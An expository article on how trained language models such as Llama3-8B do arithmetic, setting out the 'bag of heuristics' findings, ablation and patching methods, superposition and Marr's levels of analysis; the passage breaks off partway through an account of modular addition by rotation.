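# Bags of heuristics and the algorithmic level in trained language models

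## Transformers, superposition and Marr's three levels

A bag of heuristics is a collection of many simple rules inside a trained neural network, each of which raises or lowers the scores of certain answers when the input matches a pattern. The network adds up these effects to pick out the right answer, which no single rule is enough to do. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used the phrase to describe how language models do short sums, and other researchers have given similar accounts of networks that play board games. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network produces its output from the numbers inside it.

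Nikankin and colleagues use the prompt "226 - 68 =" as their running example. The language model Llama3-8B correctly completes it with 158, but we cannot tell from the answer alone which method it used. A schoolchild would get the same answer by subtracting column by column and borrowing, a clerk could look the pair up in a large enough table, and someone else might take 70 from 226 and add 2 back. No programmer chose the model's method, since training automatically adjusted its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour). Identifying the method requires some knowledge of the machinery and some ways of interfering with it. It also requires deciding what counts as a method, and for this researchers usually turn to the neuroscientist David Marr.

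### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word or a number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Llama3-8B has one token for each whole number up to 1,000, so "226 - 68 =" is four tokens long. Some other models split numbers into digits. A model that receives 226 as a single token would have to recover the digits before it could subtract in columns.

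The network converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then applies a stack of layers. At every position in the prompt, it keeps a running sum of the original vector and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. That result stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

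A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which copies information between positions. An attention head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, takes the weighted average of what it reads at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the subtraction example, the model must produce its answer at the equals sign, whose vector holds nothing about 226 or 68, so attention heads have to bring that information over.

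The second part is the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Its output is a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the vector that the layer reads from the stream. Each neuron i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both of them vectors that training has set. The product x · kᵢ is large when x resembles the key, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron therefore checks for a pattern and, if it finds one, writes a fixed vector into the stream, scaled by the strength of the match. (Llama3-8B computes the strength of the match in a slightly more complicated way, but the sum has the same form.)

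Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this picture on a 16-layer language model. They sampled 160 neurons and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for repeated patterns in these fragments and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to text that broke off partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, a neuron's value gave its highest score to the token that followed its strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In every layer, the top prediction from the neurons' summed output differed from the top prediction of each individual neuron in at least about 68% of examples.

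After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities. The conversion to logits is linear apart from a rescaling step just before it, so the logit of 158 is a sum of contributions, including those of individual neurons. One neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe is strongly active on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its value raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The neuron can do this without representing the result, because its pattern is a band of operand pairs whose difference falls between the two limits.

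An invented example shows how such rules could combine. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second adds 1 to every number from 140 to 160, and a third adds 1 to every number that ends in 8. The three neurons together add 3 to the logit of 158 and at most 2 to that of any other number.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

The simplest way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which removes its contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of prompts. If someone sets the 150-to-180 neuron to zero while the model processes "226 - 68 =" and the logit of 158 falls, the neuron was contributing to that answer. Mean ablation is often the fairer test because a neuron that is always somewhat active supplies a constant that later layers may depend on,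 and zeroing it can disturb them for reasons unrelated to subtraction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the two operations as do(S ← 0) and do(S ← ā), where S is the set of components and ā is their average activations. The notation comes from the study of causation and indicates that the experimenter fixes the value from outside.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. Nikankin and colleagues run the model on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and store its activations. They then run "226 - 68 =" and swap in one stored activation. If the component matters, the probability of 158 should fall or that of 38 should rise. Their measure averages the two relative changes:

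E = ½ [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

P is the probability before the swap and P* is the probability after it. If the swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, then E = ½ (2 + 1) = 1.5.

The result of patching depends on the second prompt. Patching "226 - 68 =" with "345 - 12 =" would miss any component that responds only to the minus sign, because its activation is the same in both. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports this problem in a programming task, where each pair of prompts shared a variable name and patching missed the part of the network that copied the name. Mean ablation avoids this problem if the averaged prompts use different names.

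A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The usual score is faithfulness:

F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a measure of performance, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If the whole model scores 1.0, the circuit 0.9 and the fully ablated model 0.2, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also tests completeness by ablating the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears.

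A faithfulness score means little unless it is reported with the measure, the kind of ablation and the set of prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in the small model GPT-2. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. Under mean ablation, which replaces activations outside the circuit with averages, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956. It agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those that the model gets wrong. When the researchers used activations from other prompts instead of averages, the faithfulness fell to 0.644. The same caution applies to the arithmetic circuits of Nikankin and colleagues, who report a faithfulness of 0.96 but used only prompts that the model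 completes correctly.

### Superposition

So far the neuron has served as the natural unit of description, but there is reason to doubt that it always is. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the first number is even". Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any one neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap. Storing features this way is called superposition.

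*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three features in two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a flat sheet, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. The network stores the active features by adding up their arrows, and reads a feature back by measuring how far the total points along that feature's arrow. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −½, so if only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, which recovers the original strengths of 1, 0 and 0 exactly.

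The readings become inaccurate when features occur together. With the first two active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU both features appear at half their true strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the total is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

Superposition works best when features are rarely present together. If three features are each present on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, then exactly one is present about 2.9% of the time, and two or more only about 0.03% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all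 five and arranged them as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is harder to infer a model's method from single neurons because one neuron may take part in several unrelated features, and one feature may be spread over many neurons. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 might have an unrelated function in an article about football, in which case ablating it would remove both functions. However, neurons that respond to several features are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both, although the features do not overlap.

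Elhage and colleagues also suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If they are right, a tidy description might hold exactly for the imagined larger network and only approximately for the real one.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three kinds of explanation. His example was a supermarket cash register.

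The computational level describes what a device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, two piles should cost the same whether paid for separately or together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions define addition. They hold regardless of how the numbers are written.

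The algorithmic level describes how the device represents its input and output, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. A cash register typically uses decimal numerals and adds them from right to left, carrying when needed. To add 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which gives 85. The implementational level describes how the machine physically performs the procedure, with gears in an old register and chips in a new one.

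Marr stressed that the levels constrain each other only loosely. Many algorithms, with different representations and steps, can compute the same function. A machine could add 38 to 47 by counting up from 47 in 38 steps, or it could first convert both numbers to binary. Edsger Dijkstra's note *Eliminating cascading carries* describes a less familiar procedure. In ordinary column addition a carry can run through the whole number, as it does in 999 + 1. Dijkstra allows negative digits, so that 999 becomes 1, 0, 0, −1, and chooses the rules so that every column can absorb a carry from its neighbour without producing a new one. All the columns can then be added at the same time.

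The same algorithm can also run on different kinds of hardware. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same right-to-left procedure as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also cites a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by a standard unbeatable procedure. Hardware still influences the choice of algorithm. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. An engineer with fast digital memory would compute it by one algorithm, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates would use another. Marr also placed the difference between serial and parallel procedures at the algorithmic level, so parallel processing does not show that a system lacks an algorithm.

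Marr advised looking at a system's failures to discover which algorithm it uses, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when the task becomes hard or information is missing. Experiments on human vision persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for depth perception, even though their theory of what it computes stayed the same. This is one more reason to take the result of Zhang and colleagues seriously, since a circuit that reproduces a model's successes but few of its errors leaves out some of the best evidence about the model's method.

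*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's three levels to language models. For the prompt "226 - 68 =", the computational level is subtraction, though the training objective was to predict the next token. The implementational level consists of the weights and activations. The algorithmic level is the difficult one. As Keller and Eisenmann observe, engineers understand the hardware well, and the program that runs a transformer is a definite series of matrix multiplications. But the same program runs whether the model is subtracting or translating French, so it does not explain how the model subtracts. That depends on what training has put into the weights.

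### What "having an algorithmic level" could mean

Someone who says that a model has no algorithm for subtraction could be denying any of three things.

In the weakest sense, a system has an algorithmic level if there is a description of how it turns inputs into outputs. Every transformer meets this condition. One could print the roughly eight billion weights of Llama3-8B with instructions for multiplying them, and a person could follow the instructions by hand to get the model's answer. People who report that a model lacks algorithms therefore can't sensibly mean that no such description exists.

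The short reading is stricter, since it requires a description of how the system works that is much shorter than the full record of its workings. Column subtraction takes a few lines and covers numbers of any length. A table of every subtraction with numbers from 0 to 1,000 and no negative results has 501,501 entries. A list of several hundred rules would fall between them, so on this reading having an algorithmic level is a matter of degree. It also depends on how much error we accept, since a brief description may match the model on most prompts and a longer one on nearly all. The description must also contain steps. "Subtract the second number from the first" is short, but it belongs to the computational level and fits every correct subtractor. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that some problems may have no short solution, because many processes act at once and their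 interaction is "its own simplest description".

A short step-by-step description can predict a system's answers correctly and still be wrong about how the system produces them. For example, column subtraction and a procedure with negative digits give identical answers, but a given machine can be using at most one of them. The causal reading therefore requires that each intermediate quantity in the description correspond to something in the system, and that changing that thing change the output as the description predicts.

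The hypothesis that Llama3-8B subtracts in columns makes a definite prediction of this kind. Column subtraction requires a borrow from the tens column for 226 − 68, because 6 is less than 8, but not for 229 − 68. If the model uses this method, some part of its activations at some layer should represent the borrow. Suppose a researcher patches that part from a run on "229 - 68 =" into a run on "226 - 68 =" and changes nothing else. The units digit should stay at 8 and the tens digit should go up by one, so the model should answer 168 instead of 158. If no part of the model behaves like this, the model does not subtract in columns, however well column subtraction predicts its answers. Failing to find such a part is weaker evidence, because superposition could spread the borrow over many neurons and the researcher may have patched the wrong ones. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a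 simple causal model correctly describes a detailed one, makes this test precise. Shi and colleagues set a similar standard in the strictest of their six grades of evidence about features, which requires an account to predict the effects of changes that nobody used to construct it.

A description can satisfy the short reading or the causal reading without satisfying both. The printed weights match the model's causal structure perfectly but are very long, while column subtraction is short but may not correspond to anything inside the model. A bag of heuristics could pass the causal test with a description that is long, parallel and only approximately accurate, and such a model would differ from one with no algorithmic level.

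## The study that found a bag of heuristics in arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether language models do arithmetic with a robust algorithm, like the vertical addition that children learn at school, or by recalling sums from their training data. They concluded that the models do neither. In the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, they attribute most of the models' accuracy to an "unordered combination" of heuristic types. This is more surprising for arithmetic than for a board game such as Othello, because a set of simple rules could conceivably identify every legal move on a small board, while no simple rule is likely to hold for every sum.

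### The models and the prompts

The experiments cover Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt has four tokens, as in "226 - 68 =", and uses one of the four basic operators. Division ignores remainders, so the right answer to "45 ÷ 4 =" is 11. In most of the experiments, the operands range from 0 to 300. The researchers left out any prompt whose answer is not a single token, which excludes negative results and very large ones. They also put no worked examples in the prompts, because examples could activate components unrelated to arithmetic.

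Llama3-8B answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions correctly. Llama3-70B does better on multiplication (99%) and worse on division (73%). The two older models do poorly. Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. Both score higher on division, largely because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. GPT-J is more accurate with small numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) measured its accuracy at 80.5% on additions with operands below 100.

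### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of a model that matter, replacing one attention head or MLP layer at a time on 100 prompts per operator. Very few heads had a noticeable effect. In Llama3-8B, one head copies information about the first operand to the equals sign, another copies the operator, and a third the second operand. When the researchers prevented earlier heads from carrying anything else to those positions, the circuit performed as well as before, so each of these heads delivers information about a single token. Addition, subtraction and division need 6 heads each, and multiplication needs 20.

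The first MLP layer processes each number before the heads copy it, and some of its neurons respond to properties of that number. One is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The heads therefore copy information about such properties to the equals sign, along with the identity of 226 or 68.

The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the activations at one layer and one position. The probes were accurate only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the network. Almost all of the circuit's components beyond that point are MLP layers, so these layers must write the answer into the residual stream.

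The circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 is an average over the four operators, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. Faithfulness is based on the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit of any token, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit answers 96% of prompts correctly. If the correct answer has a logit of 20 and a wrong one has 20.5, the circuit gives the wrong answer, but the ratio is still about 0.98. An average of 0.96 could come from a few prompts where the correct answer's logit is far below the largest, or from many where it is slightly below.

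Finally, the researchers patched individual neurons in the later MLP layers and found that only a few had a large effect. Faithfulness remained high when they kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer (about 1.5% of the total), or 3,200 across 16 layers, and replaced the rest with their averages. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were not important for any other operator, so the researchers treated each operator as having its own circuit.

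### Sorting neurons into types

Nikankin and colleagues mapped each important neuron's activation for every pair of operands from 0 to 300. Many of the maps show a recognizable pattern, such as a diagonal band or a regular grid. The researchers also multiplied each neuron's value vector by the model's final matrix to see which numbers the neuron promotes.

This comparison revealed a difference between direct and indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both operands, and its value raises the logits of the matching results, as with the neuron for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. An indirect heuristic depends on only one operand, and its value often doesn't promote a sensible set of answers. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to additions whose first operand is small, but the numbers it promotes most include 922, 169, 322 and 258. The researchers suggest that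 such neurons supply information for later layers to use.

From these maps the researchers defined five types of heuristic:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies between two limits | An addition neuron that promotes the numbers from 250 to 259 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | A multiplication neuron that promotes 585, 936, 546 and other multiples of 13 |
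| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | An addition neuron that promotes 164, 163, 464, 363 and similar numbers |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | A subtraction neuron that promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | The result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers (division only) | A division neuron for the results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

An automatic procedure then matched neurons to specific rules of these types. For example, the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180" holds for 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions that have operands from 0 to 300 and no negative result. The procedure picks the 4,216 prompts on which a neuron has the most effect and counts how many satisfy the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label. For a direct heuristic, the effect is the neuron's activation multiplied by the logit that its value gives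 to the correct answer. For an indirect heuristic, it is the activation alone. A neuron can get several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator got at least one. The rest have patterns that the researchers could not describe.

The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks because the threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the size of the result would overlap by about 9% with the rule for 150 to 180, since 4,216 is about 9% of 45,451, so it would need a strong pattern to reach 60%. But half of all subtractions have an even first operand, so an irrelevant neuron would overlap by about 50% with that rule and might not need much more to get the label. There are also many possible rules. The modulo type alone covers 83 remainders, each of which can apply to an operand or to the result. The researchers had no independent record of what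 each neuron does, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating the number of false matches by hand.

### Working through 226 − 68

Three invented rules can show how a collection of this kind arrives at an answer. For "226 - 68 =", suppose that a model has one rule for results between 150 and 180, one for results that end in 8, and one for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The model could check each condition without doing the subtraction. A rough estimate of the two numbers is enough for the range, and their last digits show that the result ends in 8. When divided by 3, 226 leaves 1 and 68 leaves 2. The difference between these remainders is 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to a remainder of 2 because adding 3 to a number doesn't change its remainder.

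Only 158, 168 and 178 lie between 150 and 180 and end in 8. They leave remainders of 2, 0 and 1 when divided by 3, so only 158 satisfies all three rules. Column subtraction uses a borrow to decide between 158 and 168, but this example has no such step and uses the rule about division by 3 instead.

The example simplifies by treating the rules as filters that strike out candidates. Real neurons add to logits and do not exclude anything. If each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that satisfies it, then 158 gets 3, but 44 other numbers up to 1,000 satisfy two of the rules and get 2. A lead of 1 makes 158 only about 2.7 times as probable as each of those 44, so its probability would be very low. If ten neurons implemented each rule, the lead would be 10, and the probability of 158 would be about 99.8%. A model that works this way therefore needs many overlapping neurons, even if a few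 rules would be enough in principle.

If the rule about division by 3 is missing, the numbers 158, 168 and 178 tie for first place when the remaining rules are added up. If the range rule is missing instead, 34 numbers tie. In either case, the model would depend on whatever other rules it has to break the tie.

### Knocking neurons out

Maps and labels show only that a neuron's activity fits a rule. Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the neurons contribute to the answers.

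In one experiment they removed one heuristic at a time by setting every neuron with that label to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy the heuristic's rule and 100 that do not. For example, "226 - 68 =" satisfies the rule "the first operand is even". Accuracy on the prompts that satisfy the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most heuristics, this fall was larger than the fall on the other prompts.

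If each heuristic were essential to its prompts, accuracy would have fallen much further. The researchers give two reasons why it did not. Some neurons don't respond to many of the prompts their label covers, and several types of heuristic support each prompt, so the others can often make up for the loss. This overlap fits the idea of a bag of heuristics, but the result is hard to interpret because a poor label for a neuron would also produce a small fall.

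In the other experiment, the researchers chose neurons separately for each prompt. They used the operands and the correct result to determine which heuristics applied, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of important neurons that belonged to other heuristics. The comparison is fair because both sets came from the same circuit. The result shows that the labels help identify the neurons a given answer depends on.

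The choice of neurons is somewhat circular, however. A direct heuristic gets a high matching score when its neuron adds a lot to the logit of the correct answer, so removing the neurons with the highest scores unsurprisingly makes that answer less likely. The experiment still shows that a general rule, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", can identify these neurons for each prompt.

### Errors and training history

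Llama3-8B still gets about 5% of the prompts wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the model has too few heuristics for some prompts, or has enough of them but with too weak an effect. They compared 50 prompts that the model gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. The prompts it gets wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. Together, these neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer when the model was wrong. The researchers take weak promotion of the correct answer to be the main cause of the errors, but the difference is small. The comparison also leaves out the logits of wrong answers, and the model makes an error whenever one of those is higher than the logit of the correct answer.

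This analysis compares neurons, not wrong answers, although Marr advised looking at how a system fails. A model that failed to borrow would answer 168 to "226 - 68 =". A model that had the three invented rules but estimated the answer's size poorly might answer 128 or 188, which both end in 8 and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, did sort wrong answers by type, but on a different task. They asked several models, the newest of them from 2025, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. In many of the errors, the model had in effect shifted one number sideways before adding. In many others, it mishandled the carry from a column that adds up to exactly 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

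The shifted numbers look like slips in column addition. The carrying errors are harder to interpret. If a procedure works out every column exactly, there is no obvious reason for it to fail more often when a column sums to 9 or 10 than when it sums to 3 or 17. Such a pattern would make sense if the procedure estimates size roughly or looks only a digit or so ahead. A model writes a 100-digit answer over many tokens, so these errors are only indirect evidence about answers that a model must produce in a single step.

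Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the heuristics replace some earlier method during training. They used Pythia-6.9B because its developers have published copies from many stages of training. They examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final model's heuristics appeared gradually over this period. At each earlier stage, the neurons that already had their final label accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

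On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues write that this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely". The evidence is weaker than that for two reasons. Step 23,000 is the earliest stage at which the model did arithmetic well, so the experiment cannot show how it first learned to. The final Pythia model also gets only 4% of subtractions right over the full range of operands, so its lack of a subtraction algorithm would tell us little about Llama3-8B, which gets 96% right.

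### From heuristics to "no algorithm"

The experiments are good evidence that a small share of the neurons in the second half of the network does most of the arithmetic computation there, and that many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. They don't establish that the model has no algorithm. None of them tests for a particular algorithm, for instance by trying to patch the borrow in a subtraction. The knockouts can't rule one out either, since an algorithm that used these neurons would also fail without them.

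The biggest difficulty is that a map of a neuron's activity does not show whether the neuron responds to the operands or to an answer computed earlier. Suppose that earlier layers had already worked out the answer 158 by some tidy method. A later neuron that was active whenever the stored answer fell between 150 and 180 would have the same map as a neuron that responded to the pattern in the operands. It would also promote the same numbers and give the same results in knockout tests. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the late layers of GPT-J in roughly this way, as reading out a sum that earlier layers have constructed on a helix.

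The probes do not rule out this possibility. They show that the answer is not available in a simple form before layer 16, but the neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24. In later work on the same model, described at the end of this section, probes could already recover more than half of the answers at layer 19. Some of the "heuristics" in the last third of the network may therefore belong to the output stage of a calculation that is already done.

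Nikankin and colleagues also argue from the model's errors, which they contrast with the theoretical robustness of a genuine algorithm. However, a system can follow an algorithm and still make mistakes, just as a schoolchild subtracting in columns sometimes forgets to borrow. An accuracy of 96% could come from a bag of heuristics or from a more orderly procedure carried out with occasional errors.

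Another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they defined the types of heuristic by hand, from patterns that people easily recognise. Someone with a different list might see a different structure in the same neurons. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons of Llama3-8B by which digit of the answer each is most sensitive to. The units-digit group included a neuron for even results, and the hundreds-digit group included a neuron for results from 900 to 999. They suggest that such heuristics may be parts of a system that handles each digit separately, but they looked at only a small sample of neurons and call this result preliminary.

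*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* also supports the general conclusion that models match patterns and do not truly compute, without relying on this list of types. It breaks arithmetic problems down into minimal mappings from a few input digits to a single output digit, and argues that models learn the simplest shortcuts that fit their training data. These patterns are again digit by digit, not ranges or remainders.

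How Llama 3 writes numbers may also favour heuristics. It reads 226 as a single token and must produce 158 as a single token too, so it has to complete the whole subtraction in one pass through the network. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might give different results. Baeumel and colleagues explain that such a model has a different task, because it needs only the next digit and can leave the others for later passes. They examined Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens, just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. Many neurons were sensitive to the hundreds digit, far fewer to the tens digit and none to the units digit.

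However, a model with single-digit tokens can work out a digit before it has to write it. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied the newer Gemma4-12B on sums and differences of no more than two digits. It found directions in the model's activations that hold the number but have little influence on the first digit. Swapping the contents of these directions between problems whose answers begin with the same digit left the first digit unchanged, but changed the second digit to match the other answer in 77.6% of cases. The model had therefore prepared the second digit before writing the first. Both this result and the earlier one would make sense if these models usually work one digit ahead, which is enough to cover a two-digit answer. Working this way involves a natural sequence of steps, which a model with one token per number does not need.

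The bag of heuristics is partly ordered. Neurons in the first layer represent each number, attention heads bring these representations together, and indirect heuristics add information that later neurons can use. Moving the indirect heuristics to the end of the network would leave no later neurons to use that information. Order is irrelevant only for direct heuristics, and only to the extent that they contribute straight to the final sum of logits, because a direct heuristic in layer 20 can also affect the input to a neuron in layer 25. Whether an algorithm needs a fixed order is a separate question, which depends on what Marr meant by the algorithmic level.

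### The same neurons in word problems and code

Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated and tested them only on bare symbols such as "226 - 68 =". If a model had learned heuristics for this format alone, it might need others to solve the same problem in a sentence. In July 2026, researchers tested this on three models from the Llama-3 family, with 8 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. They presented the same kinds of calculation as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the most important neurons for each format separately, then selected those that appeared on all three lists.

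These shared neurons were sufficient and necessary for most of the performance. When the researchers replaced all other neurons in the late MLP layers with their averages, about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to bring faithfulness close to its maximum for addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed more. Performance fell steeply when they removed only the shared neurons, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, so the result covers only the later part of the calculation.

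The format of a problem can make a large difference to whether a model solves it. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of its multiplications right in Python code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. The researchers therefore looked at cases where a model failed in one format and succeeded in another. They recorded the activations of the shared neurons during the successful run and copied them into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

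The researchers conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from a different circuit. The high rate of repair is strong evidence that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats, but weaker evidence about what causes the failures. The copied activations came from a run in which the model had already found the answer, so they would probably repair the output whatever had gone wrong earlier, including a failure to pick out the right numbers from a sentence.

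The shared neurons also tend to keep the same kind of label in each format. In Llama-3-8B, the sets of labels that a neuron received in two formats overlapped by 75% on average. The labels matched exactly across all three formats for 54% of neurons in addition and for 20% to 25% in the other operators. These figures were far above what random assignment would produce.

The model therefore has something closer to a common resource, which can take numbers from different kinds of text and produce an answer, than a separate collection of heuristics for each way of writing a problem. We would expect this of an algorithm, but a bag of heuristics can also work this way, and the experiment does not show how the rules inside the bag relate to one another. Judging by their labels, many of these neurons may also be reading out an existing result. For addition in symbols, labels that refer to the result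 outnumber those that refer to a single operand by about four to one.

Circuits can share a method without sharing neurons. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how models that accept both text and images solve five tasks, including arithmetic, in each form. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. Yet the parts that process the question or generate the answer could replace their counterparts in the other circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Juan and colleagues found a similar relationship in Gemma4-12B. When they used the directions that control the answer to a written problem for the same operation in an image, or the reverse, they recovered 53.2% of the effect on the answer. After they fitted a rotation and a change of scale, they recovered 91.4%. The model arranges numbers in the same way in both cases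 but along different directions, so a comparison of individual neurons would miss most of the similarity.

There is also some evidence that the heuristics are organised. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for this addition in every task tested. The neurons fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum on a cycle of a different length, such as 2, 5 or 10. Feucht and colleagues describe the clusters as parts of a single mechanism for addition, though on a list of heuristics they could appear as unrelated rules about remainders.

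## Cleaner descriptions of the same arithmetic

The clusters that Feucht and colleagues found raise the question of whether heuristics in general are parts of a tidier procedure. Researchers had already found such a procedure in much smaller networks. They later looked for it in full-sized language models and found several of its parts, but not the whole procedure.

### Adding by rotation

The small networks learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 8 + 6 is 2, because six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network memorised its training examples early on and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the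 training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned. It places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The network stores an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, and combines two angles according to the angle-addition formulas:

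cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

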